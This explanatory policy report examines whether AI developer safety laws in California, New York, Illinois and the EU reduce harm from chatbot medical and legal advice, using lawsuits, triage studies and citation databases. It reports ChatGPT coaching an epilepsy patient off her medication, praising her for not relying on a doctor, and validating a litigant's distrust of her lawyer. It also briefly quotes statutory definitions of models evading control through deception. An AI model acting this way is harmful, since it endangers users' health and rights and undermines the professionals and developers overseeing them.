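# Whether safety rules for AI developers reduce harm to people who ask chatbots for medical or legal advice

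## What the question is and what would have to be true

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer medical and legal questions for many millions of people every week. Some of the answers are wrong, and some people who act on them lose their health, their money or a legal right. Since 2025 California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have placed safety duties on the companies that train the most capable AI models, and those duties apply whatever people use the models for. Other laws and bills forbid chatbots to give medical or legal advice. The question is whether the safety duties can make medical and legal answers less harmful without such a ban.

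### The death of Bowen Wan

In January 2026 Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle with severe epilepsy, asked ChatGPT about taking less lamotrigine, a drug that had helped cut her seizures to a few a month. Amazon was about to lay her off, she needed a new job by mid-February to stay in the United States, and she thought the drug slowed her speech. The New York Times read her chat history. In its account, which The Indian Express ran as *When ChatGPT's medical advice led to tragedy*, the chatbot called a cut from 400 to 300 milligrams a day reasonable and achievable. She asked about 200 milligrams, then about how low she could go, and it gave her a new schedule each time. At first it suggested she consult a physician, but within hours it was praising her for no longer "relying on a doctor's prescription".

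Her parents sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, on 27 October 2026. According to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* (2026), their complaint alleges that the chatbot's schedule took her from 400 milligrams to zero in about 25 days. Doctors take patients off seizure drugs over months, and her neurologist told the Times that advising her to stop a drug that was working would have been malpractice. She described confusion and lost time as the dose fell, and the Times counted at least 158 messages or exchanges in which she voiced concern. In her last messages she asked whether to start taking the drug again. ChatGPT answered, "Maintain 0 mg tomorrow," according to Hindustan Times' *Woman dies after ChatGPT allegedly advised her to reduce epilepsy medication* (2026). She died on or about 12 February. The medical examiner gave the cause as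 sudden unexpected death in epilepsy.

No court has ruled on these claims. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care. Sudden unexpected death also occurs in people with epilepsy who take their medicine, so the examiner's finding does not establish whether or how much the taper contributed, though the complaint also cites a lamotrigine level after death of about a fifth of the usual minimum. Wan's father knew that she had at times adjusted her medicines on her own, so it is unclear what she would have done without a chatbot. According to the logs, she asked for a plan to come off a drug she needed, received one and followed it.

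If a legislature had wanted to prevent that, OpenAI would have been the remaining target for regulation, because her doctors already work under licensing law and she had not told them. OpenAI had two separate roles in what happened.

### Models, developers and deployers

A general-purpose model is a very large set of numbers that computers adjust, over weeks or months of training on text and other data, until the model can write, answer questions, summarise and program. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that California's governor requested, calls these foundation models and notes that the European Union's AI Act calls them general-purpose models. The report stresses that they take a great deal of data and computing power to produce, and that one model can support many different applications. The most capable are frontier models,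 which the California and New York laws define as general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train.

The developer is the company that trains the model. After initial training, it usually trains the model further on examples of good and bad answers. This later training shapes much of a chatbot's manner, including how readily it sends someone to a doctor. The deployer is the company that offers people a product built on the model. It writes standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, adds filters and warnings, decides what the product remembers about a user, and chooses which model the user gets.

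OpenAI both trained GPT-4o, the model Wan used, and ran ChatGPT. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), from another medical case, describes how the company divides this work. Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, alleges that GPT-4o advised him to stay in a recliner and limit his movement during dizzy spells, and that in July 2025 he nearly died of blood clots in his lungs. Although users see one company, the complaint names a nonprofit parent that governs OpenAI, a subsidiary that built, marketed and sold the product, and another that owns the model, with Microsoft's cloud supplying the computers. Large developers commonly both train models and run chatbots, most likely because chatbot subscriptions are a direct way to recover the high cost of training.

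The developer and the deployer are different organizations when, for example, a hospital runs a symptom checker on a model it rents, or a start-up sells a tenants' rights assistant built on a model that anyone can download. The developer may then never see the conversations, and a duty on the developer can help the patient or tenant only through those of the developer's safeguards that the deployer leaves in place.

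Who should carry the duty is disputed. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) uses almost exactly this situation, a user who relies on plausible but wrong medical information, to show how hard it is to identify the least-cost avoider, tort lawyers' term for the party who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. The developer could have trained the model to be more careful with medical claims, the deployer could have added guardrails or warnings, a platform that passed the answer on could have labelled it, and the user could have checked it. Curl and Rozenshtein lean towards holding developers and deployers responsible when the system fails unpredictably, and users when someone deliberately misuses it.

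OpenAI has blamed the user in a case about legal advice. Georgetown Law's *GPT, Esquire* recounts that Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim against the insurer Nippon Life in January 2024 on terms that barred her from reopening it, and that her lawyer told her so when she raised doubts. She uploaded his correspondence to ChatGPT, which supported her distrust. She then fired him, tried to reopen the case and filed dozens of motions that courts found served no legitimate legal purpose, according to Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* (2026). Nippon sued OpenAI for $10.3 million in March 2026. In May, OpenAI asked the judge to end the suit and argued that the complaint belongs with the individuals who misuse ChatGPT, according to Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026).

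### Two ways to regulate

A developer-level rule puts a legal duty on a company because it trains a general-purpose model. California's law, for example, makes developers of frontier models publish a framework for how they assess and limit severe risks. A sector-specific ban prohibits the use of AI for a given kind of work, or makes the operator liable when its AI does that work. Illinois bars companies from offering AI as a therapist, and a New York bill would cover advice that only licensed professionals may give.

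Curl and Rozenshtein divide the AI industry into seven stages, from chip makers to end users, with model developers fourth and application deployers fifth. They argue that rules become blunter the further they act from the person using the system, because the companies there know less about the use. They cite the legal scholar Samuel Carey, who thinks the European Union's focus on models creates a "regulatory blind spot" because risks appear once someone has put a model to use in a particular setting. Medical advice seems a good example, since a schedule for withdrawing lamotrigine is ordinary information for a neurologist but was dangerous for Wan.

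But Wan described the setting herself, telling the chatbot about the drug, the dose, the lapses and her fear. How a model responds to such details depends heavily on its training, which the developer controls. The argument from bluntness is therefore weaker for a long conversation with a chatbot than for a model running inside someone else's software. It still applies to the rules themselves, because a legislature that writes one duty for every use of a model will find it hard to say anything exact about seizure drugs.

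### Four conditions

For a developer-level rule to reduce consumer harm, meaning injury, financial loss or loss of rights to someone who relied on a chatbot's answer, four things must all be true:

1. The rule covers the harm.
2. The developer changes something because of the rule.
3. The change survives into the product that people use.
4. Users end up better off.

A rule that never mentions medicine could still help if it made a developer test its models more thoroughly in general, so the question is whether a duty affects wrong medical and legal answers at all, even indirectly. This can't be assumed. In the Wan case, California's law was already in force when she first asked about lamotrigine, but the catastrophes it addresses are single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage.

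Developers could change the rules they set for their models. The Wan family's lawyers point to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rulebook for how its models should behave. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, the rulebook makes refusing to reproduce copyrighted text a firm rule that users cannot override, but ranks its guidance on regulated medical advice lower. The complaint argues that medication advice deserved the same hard limit. Whether a legal duty would lead a company to make this change depends partly on enforcement. Curl and Rozenshtein ask whether anyone can observe compliance, which agency will pursue violations, and whether the penalty deters, and they add that the likelihood of being caught deters far more than the size of the fine. A regulator can easily see that a company has published a safety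 document, but it is much harder to see whether the staff follow it. The rule also changes nothing if the company only publishes a description of what it was going to do anyway.

An improvement in a model may not reach the user. OpenAI says its newer models are better at recognising situations that may need urgent attention. It already offered newer models in January 2026, yet it kept GPT-4o in the consumer version of ChatGPT until 13 February, the day after Wan's estimated death. Good behaviour can also fade during a long conversation. Within hours, Wan's chatbot had stopped advising a visit to a doctor. Winters alleges a slower change. In October 2024 a question about numbness in his thigh brought a reminder to consult a healthcare provider, but by the following year he was getting care plans without that reminder. If both accounts are right, the model could have passed a test that graded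 only its first reply to a single question.

A rule that changes what chatbots tell people can still leave them worse off. Wan also used ChatGPT to navigate health insurance and disability benefits, and Winters turned to the internet after several doctors had, by his account, largely dismissed his symptoms. A model that refused medical questions would have kept the bad advice from both of them, along with anything useful. Wan might then have gone back to her neurologist, but she might equally have cut her pills on her own without a plan.

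A little arithmetic shows how the conditions combine. Let *H* be the harm that chatbot advice would do without the rule, *c* the share of it that the rule covers, *r* the share of the covered harm that the developer's changes would remove, and *s* the share of that gain that survives into products. Let *D* be the new harm that the changes cause, for instance by taking away good answers. The net reduction is then

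*c* × *r* × *s* × *H* − *D*.

If each share is one half (an invented figure), the rule removes an eighth of the harm before subtracting *D*. If any share is zero, the rule has no benefit, however large the others are. The following sections test each condition against the evidence.

### What would count as evidence

The direct way to learn whether a rule works is to compare outcomes with and without it. Researchers can make that comparison over time, between places or between firms, but all three methods have problems when the rules apply to AI developers.

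Before-and-after comparisons are unreliable because models change every few months for reasons unrelated to safety rules. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT six weeks after California's law took effect. Simply comparing harm in 2025 with harm in 2026 would attribute any effects of that withdrawal to the law. The comparison would also have to account for the growing number of people who ask chatbots for medical or legal advice.

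Comparing places is little better, because a developer generally sells the same model everywhere. Wan lived in Washington State and used the same GPT-4o as people in California. If California's law had made the model safer, she would have benefited as much as they did, and comparing the two states would have shown no effect. Sector-specific bans are easier to study this way because they apply only to users in one state.

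The remaining option is to compare firms. If a law binds only developers above a threshold such as 10^26 operations, a researcher could follow developers on both sides of it. The bound group is small, though, and contains the richest companies, with the most users and lawyers, so a difference between the groups could have many causes other than the law. The best comparison would be between firms just above and just below the threshold, but there are very few of those.

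All these comparisons also need a count of harm, and nobody keeps a complete one. Lawsuits reveal the cases where someone noticed, kept the logs and found a lawyer. A person who misses a filing deadline because of a chatbot's answer may never learn why the claim failed.

Bommasani and colleagues argue that the science of AI is too immature for policy to wait for randomised trials, as it often does in medicine. They accept a wider range of evidence, including historical cases, simulations and adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. They also recommend policies that generate evidence as they run, such as a duty to report incidents. The wider standard is reasonable for a legislature that has to act before the data are available, but it is a weaker basis for saying that a rule has worked, because a simulation of developers' behaviour relies on assumptions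 about how they respond to rules, which is itself uncertain.

The rules are also very new. California's law, the first of its kind in the United States, took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. As of December 2026, the United States has only eleven months of experience with these laws, all of it in California, and no full year to compare with the year before.

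Researchers can still examine the conditions separately. The text of a law shows what it covers. Developers' disclosures and their conduct after lawsuits give some sign of whether they respond to pressure, and tests on finished products can show whether a change to the model carried over to them. Whether people are better off is the only condition suited to a randomised trial, because researchers can randomly assign chatbots to users but not laws to companies. This piecemeal evidence is better at ruling out an effect than proving one. If any condition clearly fails, the rule cannot have helped, but showing that it did help requires evidence for all four conditions, preferably for the same rule and product.

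## How often chatbot medical and legal advice harms people

Nobody has a figure for the total harm that chatbot advice does. Harm occurs when a chatbot gives a wrong answer, a person relies on it, and the person suffers an injury or loss they would otherwise have avoided. Most published figures count wrong answers. Fewer studies look at how people use the answers, and injuries and losses come to light mainly through lawsuits and court orders.

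Even a low rate of harm could affect many people. OpenAI says that one in four ChatGPT users asks it a health question every week, and that over 40 million people do so every day (Advisory Board, *How much can you trust an AI chatbot for triage?*, 2026). *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys showing that one in six American adults consults a chatbot about health at least once a month. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) cites a more recent poll, which found that one in four uses AI tools for health advice.

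### Wrong answers about emergencies

Triage means deciding how urgently someone needs care. It is a useful test of chatbots' medical advice because mistakes can kill and researchers can compare each answer with what doctors would advise.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested it on 60 patient descriptions written by clinicians, each in 16 versions that varied the patient's race and sex, the obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend or relative had played down the symptoms. In each of the 960 responses, the chatbot had to pick one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now. Where the emergency department was the only right answer, it advised seeing a doctor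 within 24 to 48 hours in 33 of 64 responses (52%), an error doctors call under-triage.

The 52% error rate (33 of 64 responses) comes from only two medical conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. The researchers described each with and without test results, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In one asthma answer, the chatbot correctly identified a raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign of failing breathing, then dismissed it. ChatGPT Health never understated the urgency of four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta) in 128 responses. Across both sets, the error rate was 33 in 192, or 17%. Neither percentage measures how often real users get such errors, because the researchers chose the cases.

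ChatGPT Health also advised more care than the patient needed in 83 of 128 responses about minor complaints, usually a visit to a doctor and never the emergency department. Its suicide safeguard was inconsistent. When the patient was a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills, a banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 versions of the description without test results, but in none of the 16 that added normal results.

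The question format may have caused some of these errors. People do not usually ask a chatbot for a letter from A to D, and the test also barred the chatbot from asking questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same 60 descriptions to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They did not test ChatGPT Health itself. The models underestimated the urgency of the asthma and ketoacidosis cases in 17% of responses to the original prompt, and in 50% when the cases came as ordinary messages and the models could answer freely. But in every one of those free-text errors, the model advised seeing someone the same day, which the graders scored one level below an emergency.

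In a separate experiment with a different asthma case, the effect was reversed. GPT-5.2 chose the letter for emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts, but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could use its own words. So a law that made developers report a triage error rate would have to standardize the wording of the questions, the answer format and the grading method, or comparing the companies' rates would mean little.

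Results for more recent products look better. In July 2026, Xiao, Liao and colleagues, in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, asked ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 150 questions about breathing and lung problems. They used the companies' public websites, so the answers were roughly what a member of the public would get. The doctors who graded the answers did not know which model had written them. On the 50 high-risk questions, ChatGPT under-triaged 8%, Gemini 16% and Grok 22%. Across all 150 questions, 3.3%, 6.0% and 10.0% of their answers, respectively, had major safety errors. The gap between ChatGPT's 8% and the other study's 52% doesn't measure progress, because the two teams used different cases and different grading. OpenAI and Google have released newer models since July, so these results are already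 somewhat dated.

Users would struggle to spot the bad answers from their tone. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) had each chatbot rate its own confidence. The chatbots underestimated the urgency of 23 psychiatric emergencies and reported high confidence each time, as they did for nearly all their answers.

Chatbots also differ in how often they advise people to see a professional, which Wan's chatbot stopped doing within hours. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of mental health answers, examined 855 responses from each model and found that the share giving this advice ranged from 63.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 97.7% for Grok 4.3. The share was higher for Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5, at 84.9%, but Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 80.7%, was below the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 93.3%. The audit attributes the differences between models to each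 developer's house style. If that is right, developers could raise the share if they had a reason to, though the extra advice would help only users who act on it.

### What people do with the answers

None of these tests included people asking for advice. Bean and colleagues ran a randomised trial at Oxford that did, with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant read one or two of ten scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and imagined having the symptoms at home. They then named conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different chatbot, running on GPT-4o (the model Wan used), Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly search engines and trusted sites such as the National Health Service's.

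When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better or worse than the control group at choosing an action, but they did worse at naming a condition, which the control group did more than 40% of the time, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*.

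GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases when it had the whole scenario, but in only 65.7% of its conversations with participants. In 16 of 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important symptoms. The models also gave inconsistent advice. When two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Even when the right condition came up, many participants did not pick it out. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only about a third of the suggestions were right.

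A developer that tests its model only on exam questions and simulated patients could report excellent results for a product that leaves its users no better informed. Bean and colleagues found that models scoring over 80% on medical exam questions that matched the study's scenarios sometimes had users who scored below 20%. They also replaced the participants with a second model that played the patient. These simulated patients did better than real people, and their results barely predicted which scenarios real people would get wrong.

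Nobody in the trial was ill, and people may use a chatbot differently when asking about their own health, as Ethan Goh of Stanford points out in the New York Times report *Chatbots de inteligencia artificial* (Rosenbluth). The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT four days after the trial was published in February 2026. OpenAI told the Times that its current models answer health questions significantly better. But a GP who worked on the trial says in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that triage studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain.

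Neither argument is conclusive. GPT-4o could already answer correctly in 95% of cases, so a model with more medical knowledge could improve little unless it also held better conversations. The triage studies mostly test models with one complete message, so they can't show whether newer models draw out details that a worried person forgets to mention.

In *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), Google randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users with real symptoms to five versions of a chatbot built on its Gemini models. One version let the user lead, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four asked follow-up questions before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, and were on average 27.6% more accurate, judged against the diagnoses that participants later reported from their own clinicians. The versions differed only in their instructions, so a deployer could make this improvement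 without any change by the developer. But the study had no group without a chatbot, relied on participants' own reports of their diagnoses, and did not follow what happened to their health.

How much people believe chatbots is less clear. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians saw clear differences in quality between answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, while ten lay people rated all three about equally well. Ten people with an average age of about 25 can't represent the public. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of published studies, describes experiments in which people said they would follow a chatbot's advice less readily than a physician's, but these recorded only intentions. Participants in the Oxford trial often passed over correct suggestions, whereas Wan followed a dangerous schedule for weeks, so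 people can trust chatbots too little or too much.

### Why an error rate is not a harm rate

Most health questions are not about emergencies, so multiplying ChatGPT Health's 52% error rate by 40 million daily users gives far too many missed emergencies, about 20 million a day. A better estimate needs several more numbers, and the ones below are invented.

Suppose that 40 million people ask a chatbot a health question on one day, and that one in 1,000 of them has an emergency. Assume that half of those 40,000 people follow the chatbot's advice and half ignore it, and that half of each group would have gone to hospital without the advice. Assume also that staying at home injures one in ten of the people with an emergency who do so.

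Under these assumptions, a wrong answer injures someone only if that person follows the advice, would otherwise have gone to hospital, and is among the one in ten who are injured, which happens with one wrong answer in 40. A right answer prevents an injury only if the person follows it and would otherwise have stayed at home and been injured, which also happens one time in 40. The table applies these rates to both error rates from the ChatGPT Health test.

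| | 52% of emergencies missed (asthma and ketoacidosis only) | 17% missed (textbook emergencies included) |
|---|---|---|
| People with an emergency | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Told to wait | 20,625 | 6,875 |
| Injuries caused | 516 | 172 |
| Told to go to hospital | 19,375 | 33,125 |
| Injuries prevented | 484 | 828 |
| Net effect | about 30 more injuries | about 660 fewer injuries |

The columns differ only in their mix of emergencies. At the higher error rate, the chatbot fails most people who have an emergency but injures about one in 78,000 of the day's users. At the lower rate, it leaves the population better off but still injures 172 people, any of whom might have a strong lawsuit.

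The result depends just as much on what people would have done otherwise. If nine in ten of them, rather than half, would have gone to hospital without the chatbot, its right answers prevent far fewer injuries, its wrong answers cause more, and the second column changes from about 660 fewer injuries to about 140 more.

### Compared with what

For most people with a phone, the alternative to a chatbot is a web search. The Oxford trial compared the two directly and found that people using 2024 chatbots were worse at naming the condition than people using search, and about equally good at choosing what to do. Doing no better than a search engine on that choice is a poor result for a product that claims to help, but it also means the trial found no sign that chatbots made people's choices of care worse.

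People can also use symptom checkers, which are websites and apps that ask a set series of questions. In *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy*, an early test on the records of 37 emergency patients, ChatGPT gave unsafe triage advice in 41% of cases when running on GPT-3.5 and 22% when running on GPT-4, compared with 19% for the symptom checker WebMD and 14% for another, Ada. Later chatbots may have caught up. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* (Brown, 2025) ran ten scenarios through GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the NHS 111 online checker. Both chatbots recognised all five emergencies, while NHS 111 missed one. NHS 111 got every non-emergency right, but the chatbots sometimes recommended emergency assessment for a kidney infection. With only ten scenarios, one different answer would have changed the comparison.

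There is also some evidence that the purpose-built tools help patients. Cheng (2026) reports, in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment led to more appropriate patient care-seeking decisions*, that Cotte and colleagues found an AI symptom checker reduced patients' uncertainty and led to more appropriate use of health care.

Chatbots have looked good in comparisons with doctors, but the doctors have usually been at a disadvantage. Breda and colleagues had clinicians read 517 of the chatbot's conversations and list the likely diagnoses. Other clinicians, who did not know which lists were the chatbot's, judged its lists more accurate, with odds of including the right diagnosis about 2.6 times as high. The clinicians who wrote the lists could not examine the patients or ask their own questions, as a doctor in a clinic would.

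In 2025 Google's medical chatbot AMIE took histories from 98 patients who had booked urgent appointments at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Clinicians monitored the chats, ready to step in. According to TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*, they never had to stop a chat for safety, though they clarified a point in five cases and flagged one invented statement. The study had no comparison group, covered one hospital and was funded by Google's parent company, as Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) notes. It is good evidence that a specialised chatbot can be safe with a doctor watching, but nobody was watching in Wan's case.

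The clearest benefits come from uses that lead people to a doctor instead of replacing one. Tan and colleagues, also at Google, studied 802 American adults preparing for appointments. Some used a chatbot instructed to ask about the visit, explain what to expect and draw up questions for the doctor. Others used the same model with minimal instructions. Afterwards, 73.8% of the first group said they felt prepared, against 57.0% of the second. Clinicians who reviewed the conversations rated both versions highly for safety. The study compared two chatbots, so it can't show that either works better than a list of questions on paper, and only 95 conversations produced a reply to the follow-up survey two weeks later. People already use chatbots to prepare for appointments, and a ban on medical advice would end this if it made companies refuse all health questions.

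None of these trials included people who got no advice. That may be the real alternative for someone who can't afford a doctor or get an appointment, and a chatbot with a fairly high error rate could still be better than nothing. The same chatbot would harm a patient who, like Wan, already had a specialist and stopped consulting her. An average over both kinds of user hides this difference, and a rule that makes every answer more cautious will help patients like Wan more than people who have no doctor to ask.

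### Invented citations in court

The evidence on legal advice consists of recorded failures. Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher in Paris, maintains *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions about filings that contained material an AI system had made up, usually a citation to a case that does not exist. In June 2026 it had 1,600 cases from 35 countries, according to *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). On 10 October it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a company blog.

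People without lawyers account for most of the American cases. Riana Pfefferkorn, who analysed the database for Stanford Law School, called it a scandal that free or cheap AI tools had betrayed so many of them, in a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. She added that most Americans can't afford a lawyer. Some lawyers also fail to check citations. Pfefferkorn's write-up for Stanford CIS (2025), the law school's Center for Internet and Society, covers orders from June 2023 to early October 2025. Among the cases involving lawyers, the invented material came from the plaintiff's lawyers in 56% and from the defence in 31%.

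An entry in the database establishes more than a triage test does, because the answer was wrong and somebody relied on it enough to put it before a judge. But it is much weaker evidence that the person lost anything as a result. In an Israeli case from May 2025, the judge denied a motion containing false quotations from people representing themselves, but the motion might have failed anyway. In an Alberta case that July, the court simply disregarded the fabricated citations, as Charlotin records. Jeffrey Kotchka, who represented himself in an Arizona probate appeal, had a clearer loss. He reportedly received sanctions over false citations, according to AI Incident Database's *Pro se litigants*. Charlotin's database lists the AI tool only as "implied" in the Alberta and Israeli cases, so people may have invented the false material in a few entries without using AI.

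The database also covers a narrow part of legal advice. In a description reprinted in beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin says that the database does not track all fake citations or all uses of AI in court filings. It can't include the tenant who moved out because a chatbot misstated the notice period, or the worker who never filed a claim. It also leaves out people whom a chatbot helped to write a good letter or meet a deadline. Because it lists only failures, it can't show how often chatbots leave people who can't afford a lawyer better off than if they had filed alone or not at all.

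The count has climbed steeply. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reported 712 decisions, about 90% of them written in 2025. But the count could rise even if each new model invented fewer citations, because more people use chatbots in court, judges and opponents have learned to check citations, and readers send Charlotin cases they find. The records aren't detailed enough to separate these effects, because most of the cases in Pfefferkorn's sample did not name the AI tool, and half of those that did involved some version of ChatGPT.

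### What nobody counts

Nobody knows whether harm is rising or falling, because there is no complete count of it. Measuring a trend would require asking successive models the same questions in the same format and repeating a trial like Oxford's with each generation. In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the researchers who tested ChatGPT Health stress that they did so at a single point in time and call for continuing independent evaluation.

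Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, has warned that GPs increasingly have to begin consultations by "undoing" wrong information from AI, according to Pulse's *ChatGPT failed to spot over 50% of medical emergencies, study finds*. Whitty is well placed to hear about this, but his warning is an impression, and it concerns only patients who reached a doctor.

Larger datasets do not record outcomes. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* analysed 116,890 sessions on Symptomate, a public symptom checker. The data included what users reported, how urgently the tool told them to seek care, and what they said they would do next, but not whether they went to a doctor or whether the advice was right.

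Chatbot companies have far more conversations than that, but they also don't see what happens to users after the chat ends. Hospitals and courts see what happened to people but rarely learn what a chatbot told them beforehand. Measuring *H* would require linking chat records to hospital and court records, with the patient's or litigant's consent, for enough people to include those who followed good advice and came to no harm.

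## What the developer laws require and whether a wrong answer is covered

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all require AI developers to report incidents, but they define an incident differently. If a chatbot gives a wrong medical answer and the patient dies, the company that trained the model almost certainly does not have to report the death under the three state laws, but it probably does under EU law.

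### Who has to comply

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, came first, and New York and Illinois follow its wording closely. New York's RAISE Act was stricter when the legislature first passed it. It would have made large companies undergo outside audits and hold back models that could cause "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced that text with a near copy of California's, without the audits or the limit on releases. The governor signed it on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The new text also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New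 York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, repeats California's definitions and adds a yearly audit.

All three laws apply to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning, so a company can exceed the limit by continuing to train an existing model. The heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

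The computing threshold applies to each model as well as to the company. A developer must report incidents only for its frontier models, and California encourages reports about others. OpenAI has not published how much computing went into GPT-4o, the model Bowen Wan used. If it took less than 10^26 operations, SB 53 required no incident report about that model, even if OpenAI's later models make it a large frontier developer. The law may likewise not cover free users' conversations if a company serves them with a smaller, cheaper model.

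| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after having good reason to believe it happened | 72 hours after having good reason to believe it happened |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
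| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |

Only the state attorney general can sue for these penalties, which apply only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents but face no such penalty if they don't. New York's law and the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* both rule out private lawsuits over violations. All three laws leave existing remedies in place, so families can still bring the kind of suit that Wan's parents filed.

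### What developers must do

California requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what it does when a model crosses one, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) from theft. The state doesn't set the thresholds. It can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, but not for writing a lenient one that covers every required topic.

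Any frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model. The report must give the model's release date, supported languages, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from using their models inside the company, normally every three months.

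New York and Illinois also require large developers to register. According to a National Law Review guide to the RAISE Act, New York has already opened its filing portal, and its attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026.

Illinois requires an independent auditor with access to unredacted documents to report on whether the developer has substantially complied with the framework section of the act. This audit is the strongest check in any of the three laws, because someone outside the company finds out whether the staff follow the published document. But the framework section deals only with catastrophic risk, so a developer could pass every year while its model gives poor advice about chest pain.

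### Scale and conduct

In all three states, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will help to cause a single incident on the scale already described, with more than 50 people killed or badly hurt or over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
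- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The laws also exclude risks from information available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. To be covered, a risk must be large enough and involve conduct the laws list. Bad medical or legal advice will rarely cause enough harm in a single incident, and it hardly ever involves the listed conduct.

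Developers must report critical safety incidents, and there are four kinds. The first is unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury. The second is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". The third is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". The fourth is a model using deception, outside a test, to get round its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

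Most of the incidents these laws cover don't require 50 victims. A single injury is enough if someone has stolen the model's weights or the developer has lost control of the model. Harm from a catastrophic risk may not require 50 victims either. If a model helped someone make a nerve agent that could have killed hundreds but killed three, the risk was catastrophic and the three deaths resulted from it. One badly advised patient falls outside these laws more because of the kind of event than the number of victims.

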